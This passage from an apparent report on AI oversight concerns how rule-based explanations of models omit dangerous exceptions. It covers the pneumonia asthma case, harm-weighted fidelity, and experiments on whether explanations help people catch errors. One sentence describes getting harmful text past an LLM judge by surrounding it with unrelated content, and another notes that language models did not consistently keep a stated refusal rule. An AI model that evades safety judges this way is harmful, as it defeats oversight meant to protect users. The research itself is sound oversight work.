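### Proving that the list is complete

A formal proof can show that no exceptions remain, which sampling cannot do. Like the repair of single rules, it requires a solver and access to the model's internals. The tester can use the solver to search directly for the dangerous exceptions, patients whom the rule would admit but the model would send home. Suppose the solver finds a 70-year-old with asthma. The tester records asthma as an exception, excludes patients with asthma and searches again, and the solver finds a patient with no blood pressure reading. If she records that exception, excludes those patients too and the third search finds nobody, her list of exceptions of this kind is complete.

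Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that deciding whether a rule holds for a neural network of ReLU units is co-NP-complete. ReLU units, a common type, output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A false rule always has a short disproof that a computer can verify quickly, but no known method can confirm every true rule in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

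The problem is hard because the units can be on or off in so many combinations. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula, and a computer can quickly find any counterexample by solving linear inequalities. But 100 units have about 10³⁰ on-off patterns, and a proof that the rule has no exceptions must account for all of them. Wurm proves hardness by turning any logic puzzle of a standard type into a network and a rule that holds only if the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking rules would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

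This result covers the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to check. Bassan and colleagues' checks took minutes or hours on image networks and seconds on boosted trees. A hospital with a large network should still expect some queries to end without an answer. The tester should report those as unresolved, because a solver that ran out of time has not shown that the rule is correct.

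Wurm also proves that it is hard to check whether a set of rules determines the output for every input. Even rules that do can be wrong, so this property is a weak safeguard for an overseer. The hospital's explanation covers every patient because it includes "otherwise admit", but it is wrong about 100 of them. Another of Wurm's theorems shows that no finite set of ordinary if-then rules can fix a ReLU network's output exactly on every input, unless the network always gives the same output. The proof depends on an output that varies continuously, such as a risk score. If the network only decides yes or no, a finite set of rules can describe it exactly, as long as their conditions may use weighted sums of features, though there may be far too many rules to read.

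### Asking people who know the work

Doctors can help find omitted exceptions without knowing anything about the model. A tester can ask them which kinds of pneumonia patient they would be most alarmed to see sent home, then run the model on records of such patients. Doctors would probably name patients with asthma, but they might not think of records with a blank blood pressure field, so the tester should also ask the people who enter the data.

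In *Augmenting Intelligence*, Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun (2025) combined automated rules with human ones to predict which customers would leave a company. The program mostly found broad patterns among the customers who stayed, although most customers left. Krukrubo and colleagues suggest that satisfied customers resemble one another, while unhappy ones leave for many specific reasons, which a program biased toward simple rules tends to miss. They used domain knowledge to add rules for these reasons, such as a payment more than 20 days late. The score below is the share of customers for whom the system got both the outcome and the explanation right.

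| System | Human rules | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 0 | 75.15% |
| Combined | 3 | 90.05% |
| Combined | 4 | 94.00% |
| Human only | 8 | 92.90% |

The evidence comes from one data set, and the rules describe customers, not the decisions of an existing model. The comparison may also favour the combined system with four human rules, because a system with fewer rules has fewer possible explanations. The more useful result is that the automated program missed specific risks even when the cases at risk were common.

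Krukrubo and colleagues chose the four human rules partly by how many leavers each one captured. They treated any rule that captured fewer than 1% as a candidate to hand to the automated program, arguing that experts overestimate how often rare events happen. This is a poor way to choose exceptions, because a rare event can need a rule if it does enough harm, and by their own account the automated program is weak at finding specific risks. A 1% cutoff would exclude both the hospital's older asthma patients and its patients without a reading.

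### How the pneumonia project found its exceptions

The Pittsburgh pneumonia project planned a clinical trial in which a model would help decide which patients needed hospital care. Caruana and colleagues report that, on one of the project's data sets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler method, had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

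The network's high score could not reveal the asthma problem, because asthma patients in the test data had also done well after intensive care. The team learned of it from the rule program, which was less accurate but readable.

Once the team knew about asthma, they could try to repair the network by retraining it without asthma patients, removing the asthma feature, or relabeling the asthma patients as having died. Caruana later warned that removing such features does not solve the problem. One likely reason is that other features, such as wheezing, partly reveal who has asthma. None of these repairs would have fixed any other "bad patterns" (Caruana 2017, talk slides) that the rule program had missed. For the trial, the team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let anyone see and change the weight on asthma.

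Caruana and colleagues built a readable model in 2015 from data on 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The model consisted of 56 graphs, one for each of the 46 features and ten for pairs of features. Because every graph was shown, the patterns for lung disease and chest pain were easy to see.

An overseer of a black-box model could similarly fit a readable model of this kind to the black box's decisions and ask doctors to look for graphs that point the wrong way. If there are thousands of graphs, Caruana and colleagues suggest several ways to choose which to read first, including sorting them by the drop in AUC when a graph is removed or by the largest effect a graph can have on any one patient. Sorting by largest effect is better for finding exceptions, because a feature that matters greatly to a few patients barely changes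 the AUC.

### Weighting disagreements by harm

Harm-weighted disagreement counts each disagreement by the harm done if the overseer believes the rule:

harm-weighted disagreement = the sum of h(x) over all cases x with R(x) ≠ M(x),

where h(x) is the harm for case x. When the disagreements fall into groups, the total for each group is its number of cases multiplied by the harm per case.

Suppose the hospital's doctors assign a harm of 1 to each fever patient. The overseers expect these patients to go home, but the model admits them, so the hospital plans for too few beds. Admission also puts these patients at risk, because hospitals are dangerous for patients who don't need to be there, as Caruana and colleagues note. The doctors assign 50 to each older asthma patient and each patient without a reading, because the overseers believe these patients are in hospital when the model has sent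 them home.

| Exception | Patients | Harm each | Total harm | Fidelity after stating it | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 300 | 1 | 300 | 99.0% | 6% |
| Asthma, 65 or over | 80 | 50 | 4,000 | 96.8% | 75% |
| No blood pressure reading | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 96.2% | 19% |

The original explanation has a fidelity of 96% and a total harm of 5,300. Stating only the fever exception raises fidelity to 99% and reduces total harm to 5,000. Stating only the other two exceptions raises fidelity to just 97% but reduces total harm to 300. A developer who chose between these two explanations by fidelity would pick the one with almost 17 times the harm.

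The measure evaluates the explanation, not the model. Sending the 120 younger asthma patients home is dangerous, but they add nothing to the total because the rule correctly describes the model's decision. Stating an exception helps patients only if someone acts on it.

The total is a minimum because it leaves out exceptions that nobody has found. Sampling can set an upper limit on how many patients those exceptions affect. If the hospital checks 3,000 new patients and finds no disagreements outside the three known groups, it can be 95% confident that unknown exceptions affect at most about 0.1% of patients, or 10 in every 10,000. At a harm of 50 each, those 10 patients could add 500 to the total, which is more than the fever exception adds.

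### Varying the weights

These harm weights are guesses, and two doctors could easily disagree about them. The table shows what happens if the weights for asthma and missing readings change while the weight for fever stays at 1.

| Harm per asthma or missing-reading patient | Removed by stating fever | Removed by stating asthma | Removed by stating missing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
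| 5 | 38% | 50% | 13% |
| 10 | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| 50 | 6% | 75% | 19% |
| 500 | 1% | 80% | 20% |

Stating asthma removes more harm than stating fever when asthma's weight exceeds 300 / 80, or 3.75. A doctor who chose 10 and a doctor who chose 500 would therefore both put asthma first. They would disagree about second place, because the missing reading overtakes fever only above a weight of 15. If the two dangerous exceptions have different weights, the missing reading comes first only when its harm per patient is more than four times that of asthma. The doctors only need to agree on which side of these thresholds their numbers fall.

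Ordinary fidelity also involves a guess, because it gives every disagreement a weight of 1, as in the first row. Few doctors would say that an unexpected admission is as bad as an unexpected discharge. The Pittsburgh project had already considered that some errors are worse than others when it learned its rules in the 1990s.

The weights depend on what the model is for. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that uses predicted deaths to set prices and budgets. For that purpose, treating asthma as a sign of lower risk is useful and correct, so an explanation that omitted this might cost the company some money but would not endanger a patient. A developer should publish the number of cases in each group along with the weights, so that someone with a different purpose can recalculate the totals.

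### What makes an omission dangerous

The total harm from an omitted exception depends on the harm per case, the number of cases and how long it takes someone to notice the omission. The harm per case depends most directly on how severe a wrong decision is. For example, a pneumonia patient whom the model wrongly sends home could die.

The direction of the error also matters. If a rule describes a model as more cautious than it is, overseers have a reason to drop their own precautions. One example is the rule that the language models would refuse all advice about poisoning animals, which they did not always follow. If a model is more cautious than its rule, the error tends to be visible. People are more likely to ask about an unexpected patient in a hospital bed than about an empty bed.

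Who bears the harm depends on whether the disagreements are concentrated in one group. If 80 disagreements were scattered at random over 10,000 patients, each patient would have a 0.8% chance of being affected. In the hospital, they affect every asthma patient aged 65 or over, and would affect them again at each visit. A concentrated exception is also the easiest to correct, since one sentence covers it.

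How often an exception applied in the past is a poor guide to its future harm when people can make it apply. If staff under pressure to free up beds notice that the model discharges patients with no blood pressure reading, they have a reason to leave the field blank. Only 81 such patients in 10,000 would be enough for this exception to cause more total harm than the asthma exception, and 500 would bring its total harm to 25,000. Outsiders can exploit exceptions too. For example, surrounding a harmful text with unrelated content could get it past the judge that Gajcin and colleagues tested, and the judge's rules would not show this.

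Past counts are also less trustworthy when inputs are unfamiliar. One of the programs Weiss tested creates branches even for feature values that no training case at that point in the tree had. On Vote, 75% of the errors made by rules that had been right about fewer than ten training cases came from branches that had been right about one or none. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found no patient with a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff entered every normal rate as 0. If a hospital began to record actual heart rates, most of its patients would have values absent from the records used to train the model.

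Finally, some omissions are unlikely to be found any other way, because patient outcomes can hide them, as they did with asthma. Hospitals often monitor how many patients return within 30 days, but Caruana and colleagues point out that some very elderly patients die at home and so never count as readmissions. A model that wrongly discharged such patients could look successful by that measure.

Ranking these features is a matter of judgement, and none of the studies described here tests an order. When space is short, it seems sensible to start with severe omissions where the model is less cautious than the rule implies. Among those, the ones that other people can bring about should come first, because their number can rise suddenly, followed by those that routine checks would miss. Concentration and unfamiliarity matter less, because they do little damage unless the errors are also severe.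 In the hospital, asthma comes first on current numbers, but the missing reading should move ahead of it if anyone has a motive to leave the field blank.

### Writing the exceptions down

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), an overview of models that adapt to their context, recommends reporting where local and global explanations disagree and marking the regions where a global explanation is unreliable. For the hospital, the result could look like this:

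*If under 65 with normal blood pressure, send home; otherwise admit.*

*Unless the patient has asthma: the model sends asthma patients home at any age.*

*Not covered: patients with no blood pressure reading. The model sent home all 20 in the test.*

*Known disagreements: for 300 of the 10,000 test patients, the model admitted someone whom these rules would send home. Outside the groups above, it never sent home anyone whom the rules would admit.*

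An "unless" clause needs to state what the model decides when the exception applies. "Admit unless the patient has asthma" could mean that the model sends asthma patients home or that it refers them to a doctor. The clause should also name the condition that changes the decision. A developer who copied the list of disagreements would write "unless 65 or over with asthma", which wrongly makes age part of the reason.

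"Not covered" suits groups about which the developer knows too little to state a rule. Weiss's results support leaving such cases out. When the unpruned rules were applied to every case, they were wrong 18.4% of the time on average. When only the broadest rules were used, covering half of the training cases, the error rate fell to 11.4%. Pruned rules did slightly better when applied to every case (17.5%) but worse when half of the cases could be left undecided (12.9%). A developer who plans to use "not covered" should be wary of pruning, because it pushes unusual cases into the broad rules.

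A developer could also misuse the phrase to exclude every difficult case and so raise fidelity. The explanation should give the share of cases it excludes, here 0.2%, and its fidelity both with and without them.

The count of remaining disagreements should be split by direction, because 300 unexpected admissions and 300 unexpected discharges call for different responses. It should also be reported with the searches used to produce it, because "no other disagreements in 10,000 records" is a weaker claim than "no other disagreements for any possible patient", which only a solver can establish.

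If people can trigger an exception, publishing it tells them how. In the hospital, the better solution is to change the system so that it makes no decision until someone enters a blood pressure reading. Until then, the approval board and the reviewing doctors need to know about the exception, even if the hospital leaves it out of the public version.

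## Testing explanations on the people who oversee the system

A correct list of exceptions helps only if overseers use it. They may skip it, misread it or take it as a sign that someone else has already checked the system. The hospital can test this by giving the explanation to some of its doctors and board members and recording what they decide.

### What to measure

The questions a tester should ask depend on the overseer's job. A board approving a model has to foresee its decisions, so a tester can show board members a patient's case and ask what the model will decide. A doctor reviewing single cases has to notice bad decisions, so the tester shows her the case and the model's decision and asks whether she would overrule it. The board also has to approve good models and reject bad ones, so testing that ability requires both good and bad models.

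The tester should mark participants' predictions against the model's actual decisions. The MUSE and alien-rule studies marked them against the explanation instead. A participant who reads the hospital's original rule correctly will predict that the model admits a 70-year-old with asthma, and the tester should mark that prediction wrong because the model does not admit that patient.

Prediction and error detection also need separate scores. A board member who has learned that the model sends asthma patients home can predict those decisions without seeing anything wrong with them. A doctor may overrule the same decisions because she knows asthma is dangerous, even if she doesn't know how the model works.

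Questionnaires about trust and satisfaction are cheaper to run, but they don't measure whether explanations help people oversee the system. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) evaluates a prototype that gives recommendations about nurses' shift plans. Participants welcomed its explanations, and those who rated the system as more explainable also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.71). But the explanations made no significant difference to how often participants accepted the recommendations or how confident they were in their decisions. Greater trust would also have been useful only if the model was reliable enough to justify it.

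### Hit rate and false alarm rate

Two rates describe how well a reviewer notices errors:

- hit rate = wrong decisions she flags / all wrong decisions she sees;
- false alarm rate = correct decisions she flags / all correct decisions she sees.

Suppose the hospital tests three groups of ten doctors. Each doctor reviews 40 of the model's decisions, of which 10 are wrong, so each group makes 100 judgements about wrong decisions and 300 about correct ones. The results below are invented.

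| Explanation | Wrong decisions flagged | Correct decisions flagged | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 | 90 of 300 | 60% | 30% | 67.5% |
| Rules alone | 40 of 100 | 30 of 300 | 40% | 10% | 77.5% |
| Rules with exceptions | 80 of 100 | 30 of 300 | 80% | 10% | 87.5% |

Doctors who saw the rules alone caught 40 errors, compared with 60 for doctors who had no explanation. The doctors with the rules still had a higher overall score, shown in the last column, because the rules made them less likely to object to any decision and most decisions were correct.

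A tester can measure how well a group tells wrong decisions from correct ones by subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate. The difference is 30 points with no explanation, 30 with the rules alone and 70 with the exceptions. Psychologists often use a different measure, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The d′ values are 0.78, 1.03 and 2.12, so by this measure the rules alone helped slightly. The two measures can lead to different conclusions in close cases like this one, which is a good reason to publish both rates.

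A false alarm rate that looks low in a test can be a burden at work, where errors are rarer. If only the 200 asthma discharges count as wrong, doctors shown the exceptions would catch 160 errors among the hospital's 10,000 patients and raise 980 needless objections, about six for every error caught. At a false alarm rate of 30%, they would raise 2,940 needless objections.

### Choosing the test cases

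A random sample of patients makes a poor test. The rule and the model disagree on 4% of the hospital's patients, so 40 random cases contain 1.6 disagreements on average. About one in five such tests would contain no disagreements, and almost three-quarters would include no older patient with asthma. A participant who applied the rule to every patient would predict the model's output correctly 96% of the time and seem to understand the model well.

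The tester therefore has to add exceptions on purpose. The table compares a random test with one possible design.

| Patients | Average number in 40 random cases | Number in the designed test | Correct predictions by someone who only applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, under 65, normal blood pressure | 1.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Asthma, 65 or over | 0.3 | 6 | 0 |
| Asthma, under 65, normal blood pressure | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
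| No blood pressure reading | 0.1 | 6 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 37.9 | 16 | 16 |

Someone who only applies the rule now scores 22 out of 40, or 55%. That total means little by itself, because it depends on how many exceptions the tester chose to include. The separate scores for each row are more useful, and weighting them by each row's real share of patients gives an overall figure for the hospital.

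The test should include the younger asthma patients, even though the rule correctly describes the model's decision about them, because that decision is dangerous. A panel of doctors should decide beforehand which decisions count as errors. Some of the 16 ordinary patients should resemble the exceptions. For example, a 70-year-old whom the model admits, and who has chronic bronchitis but no asthma, would show whether participants wrongly apply the asthma exception to every lung disease.

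If the explanation lists every exception in the test, the doctors who get the list already have the answers. The tester could leave the missing blood pressure reading off the list for half of them. If those doctors catch fewer of the bad decisions about patients without a reading than doctors who had no list, the list has made them less watchful for exceptions it omits.

More than half of the patients in the designed test are unusual, and participants who notice will probably be more suspicious than they are on an ordinary shift. Hiding the same 24 patients among several hundred, over several days, would be more realistic. The tester should also withhold the correct answers until the end, since a doctor who is told after each case whether she was right can learn the exceptions without the explanation. Because one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other, 120 judgements from 20 doctors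 are weaker evidence than 120 judgements from 120 doctors.

### Comparison groups

A test needs at least the three groups in the invented experiment, and people should be assigned to them at random. Comparing the group that sees only the rules with the group that sees no explanation shows whether the short version helps or, as in the invented results, reduces hits. Comparing rules with and without exceptions shows what difference the exceptions make. None of the experiments described below made that second comparison.

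Leaving out the group that gets no explanation is the most damaging shortcut, because overseers often catch errors through their own knowledge. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyzes earlier work in which simple methods seemed to let people check AI systems more capable than themselves. It found that the checkers knew things the models did not, which probably contributed to the good results. This advantage shrinks as models improve. In the hospital, a doctor who overrules a decision to discharge a patient with asthma may not have used the explanation at all, and measuring how often that happens requires a group without explanations.

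Adding a group that receives no AI advice would show whether the model's decisions help the doctors. Some researchers also add a placebo, a text that looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. Using such a placebo, Bona et al. (2026) found in *Quality Without Usefulness* that an explanation raised confidence because text was present, regardless of its content. Their judges were language models, so the result is a reason to try the same control on people, but it isn't evidence of how people would respond. The hospital could use the original rule followed by three true but irrelevant sentences as its placebo. If this worked as well as the real exceptions, the doctors would be responding to the explanation's length.

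### Whether people notice what is missing

An omitted exception does most harm when the reader assumes that the explanation is complete. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested something close to this on 200 members of the British public. The explanations came from two simple models that predict the risk of disease from seven measurements and were all accurate, so any mistakes were made by the participants.

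Each participant saw four types of explanation and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Only one of the two statements could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, one chart showed how a patient's prediction would change with her body mass index and glucose. One statement was that these were the two most influential of the seven measurements, which could not be inferred from the chart. The table gives the share of correct answers. The approximate figures are converted from the published regression coefficients.

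| Explanation | Statements it settles | Statements it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Chart for two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Ranking of measurements by importance | 68% | about 20% |
| A change that would reverse the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, shown whole | 50% | about 27% |

Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%, so on three of the four types participants did worse than chance at recognising that they had not been told something. They drew the most unfounded conclusions from the two explanations they understood best. Participants who did well on the first kind of statement did no better on the second. With the ranking and the whole model, those who drew an unfounded conclusion were significantly more confident than those who saw that they could not tell.

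About half of the participants saw a decision tree as "the model itself", which is the closest the study comes to a rule set. Even with the complete tree in front of them, they were significantly worse at identifying what it did not specify than at reading what it contained.

The participants were lay people, and about four in five had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The statements that the explanation left unsettled were mostly about which measurements mattered, not about groups of patients for whom the explanation was wrong. People who take a quiz may also assume that every question has an answer. Still, the hospital could easily use the same format, for example by asking board members whether age counts for more than blood pressure in the model's decisions. The original rule doesn't settle this, so a board member who answers yes or no is inferring more than the rule supports.

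### Whether explanations help people catch errors

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent field experiment on this question, run with MIT Solve, which holds contests for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 proposals submitted to a health equity contest. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI, recommendations alone, or recommendations with a written rationale.

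Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when they had AI advice, whether or not it came with a rationale. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on an objective criterion. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible to this effect as everyone else.

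The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and adds a measure of quality. Both groups with AI advice did better than evaluators working alone, but rationales did not improve on bare recommendations. The results changed again in a 2026 version, which *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises. In that version, only bare recommendations improved decisions. Rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the advice, especially advice to reject, but no better at telling good advice from bad. The effect was strongest for borderline proposals.

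The versions therefore differ on whether evaluators who saw rationales made better decisions than those with no AI, but each reports that adding a rationale to a recommendation did not improve decisions. The measure of decision quality was also a matter of opinion. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a rejection counted as wrongful if an independent expert panel thought the proposal should have gone forward.

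The researchers attribute this to people reading the rationale instead of checking the proposal. In the 2026 version, evaluators with rationales engaged less with the submissions and were less likely to overrule the AI, even when doing so would have improved the decision. In the first version, evaluators whose mouse movements indicated deeper engagement with GPT-4's objective reasons for rejection overruled it more often. Eye tracking in the nurse scheduling study showed a similar pattern to the 2026 version. When an explanation was on the screen, participants looked more at it and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging.

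In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment with known correct answers. Each of the 320 participants judged 20 cases, predicting either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants got no explanation, and the rest got one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

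The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and a follow-up analysis found that this increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The hit rate and the false alarm rate therefore both fell, as they did for the doctors with rules alone in the invented table. About 30% of participants given the prediction alone or a neutral explanation outperformed the AI, compared with about 23% in the two groups given persuasive explanations, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants also learned after every case whether they had been right, which overseers seldom do, so real overseers might find the AI's errors harder to spot.

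All of this concerns rationales written by a language model, which Lane and colleagues describe as plausible narratives that give no genuine insight into how the model works. A rule may be easier to check, which could make a difference. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a text either by reading the text or by working through an explanation. Both were equally hard, and people accepted the answer without checking. They are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. Checking "under 65 with normal blood pressure" against a patient's chart takes seconds, while checking a rationale for rejecting a proposal means reading the proposal.

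That is a reason for hope, but there is little evidence so far. The user study of Anchors found that rules helped people predict a model's decisions, while the small study of GloVE's rules found that people did only slightly better than guessing. Neither tested whether people caught errors. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis which found that adding explanations based on features or rules often does not improve decisions compared with showing the prediction alone. They also cite an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations did help people pick mushrooms, so the effect may depend on the task. Even when a rule is quick to check, the check confirms only that the rule applies to the patient, and a busy doctor could mistake this for confirmation that the decision is right.

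Explanations can help when they reveal something the overseer objects to. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it, even though following its advice would have made the most profit. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when the explanations looked purely financial, which suggests that participants had preferred not to know whether the AI was discriminating.

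A test that shows every participant the explanation would miss whether doctors choose to read it. The hospital should let doctors decide whether to open it and record how many do. The test should also put them under the same pressures they have at work, because a doctor with a full ward and a queue of new patients has a reason not to read about the dangers of sending people home.

If a test shows that an explanation lowers the hit rate, the hospital could stop showing it during case reviews. *Innovating with Generative AI* recommends withholding rationales when people screen proposals. A milder option is for the doctor to record her own decision before she sees the model's decision or the explanation, so that she has to examine the patient first. This seems sensible if she is relying on the explanation instead of checking for herself, but none of these experiments tested it. Either way, the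 board would still need the explanation for approval.

### Approval, and questions about one group at a time

Explanations can also sway people deciding whether to approve a model. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that only 9.1% of law students who saw a bail model that used race and gender would trust it enough to deploy it. The figure was 88% among students who saw an explanation of the model that was 98.2% faithful but mentioned neither race nor gender.

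One proposal is to let overseers question the model group by group, as MUSE allows. Six more students from the same pool were allowed to explore the bail model this way, and one (16.7%) trusted it. That is close to the figure for students who saw the model itself, which suggests that this approach helps. But with only six students, the 95% interval for the true share runs from under 1% to 64%.

The follow-up also doesn't show why the other five refused. All six were questioning a bad model. The answers may have revealed the problem, or questioning any model for a while may make people distrust it. Telling these explanations apart would require including a good model in the same test. For approval, the hit rate is the share of bad models that the board rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of good models that it rejects. A test with no good models cannot measure the false alarm rate.

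The students also knew what to ask about. In a survey beforehand, they most wanted race and gender left out of bail decisions. A hospital board has no such list and may never think to ask about blank fields. A fairer trial would give some boards an open search box and others a list of groups sorted by how often the rules and the model disagree, then compare how many bad models each group of boards rejects.

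The hospital could run its own test by pairing its model with a repaired version that admits every patient who has asthma or lacks a blood pressure reading and otherwise decides as before. The best two-condition explanation for both models would be the hospital's original rule. The rule's fidelity would be 96% for the dangerous model and 95.8% for the safe one, because the safe one admits the 120 younger asthma patients whom the rule sends home. Board members who had only the rule and its fidelity score could not tell the models apart, however carefully they read, and any who relied on the score would choose the dangerous one.
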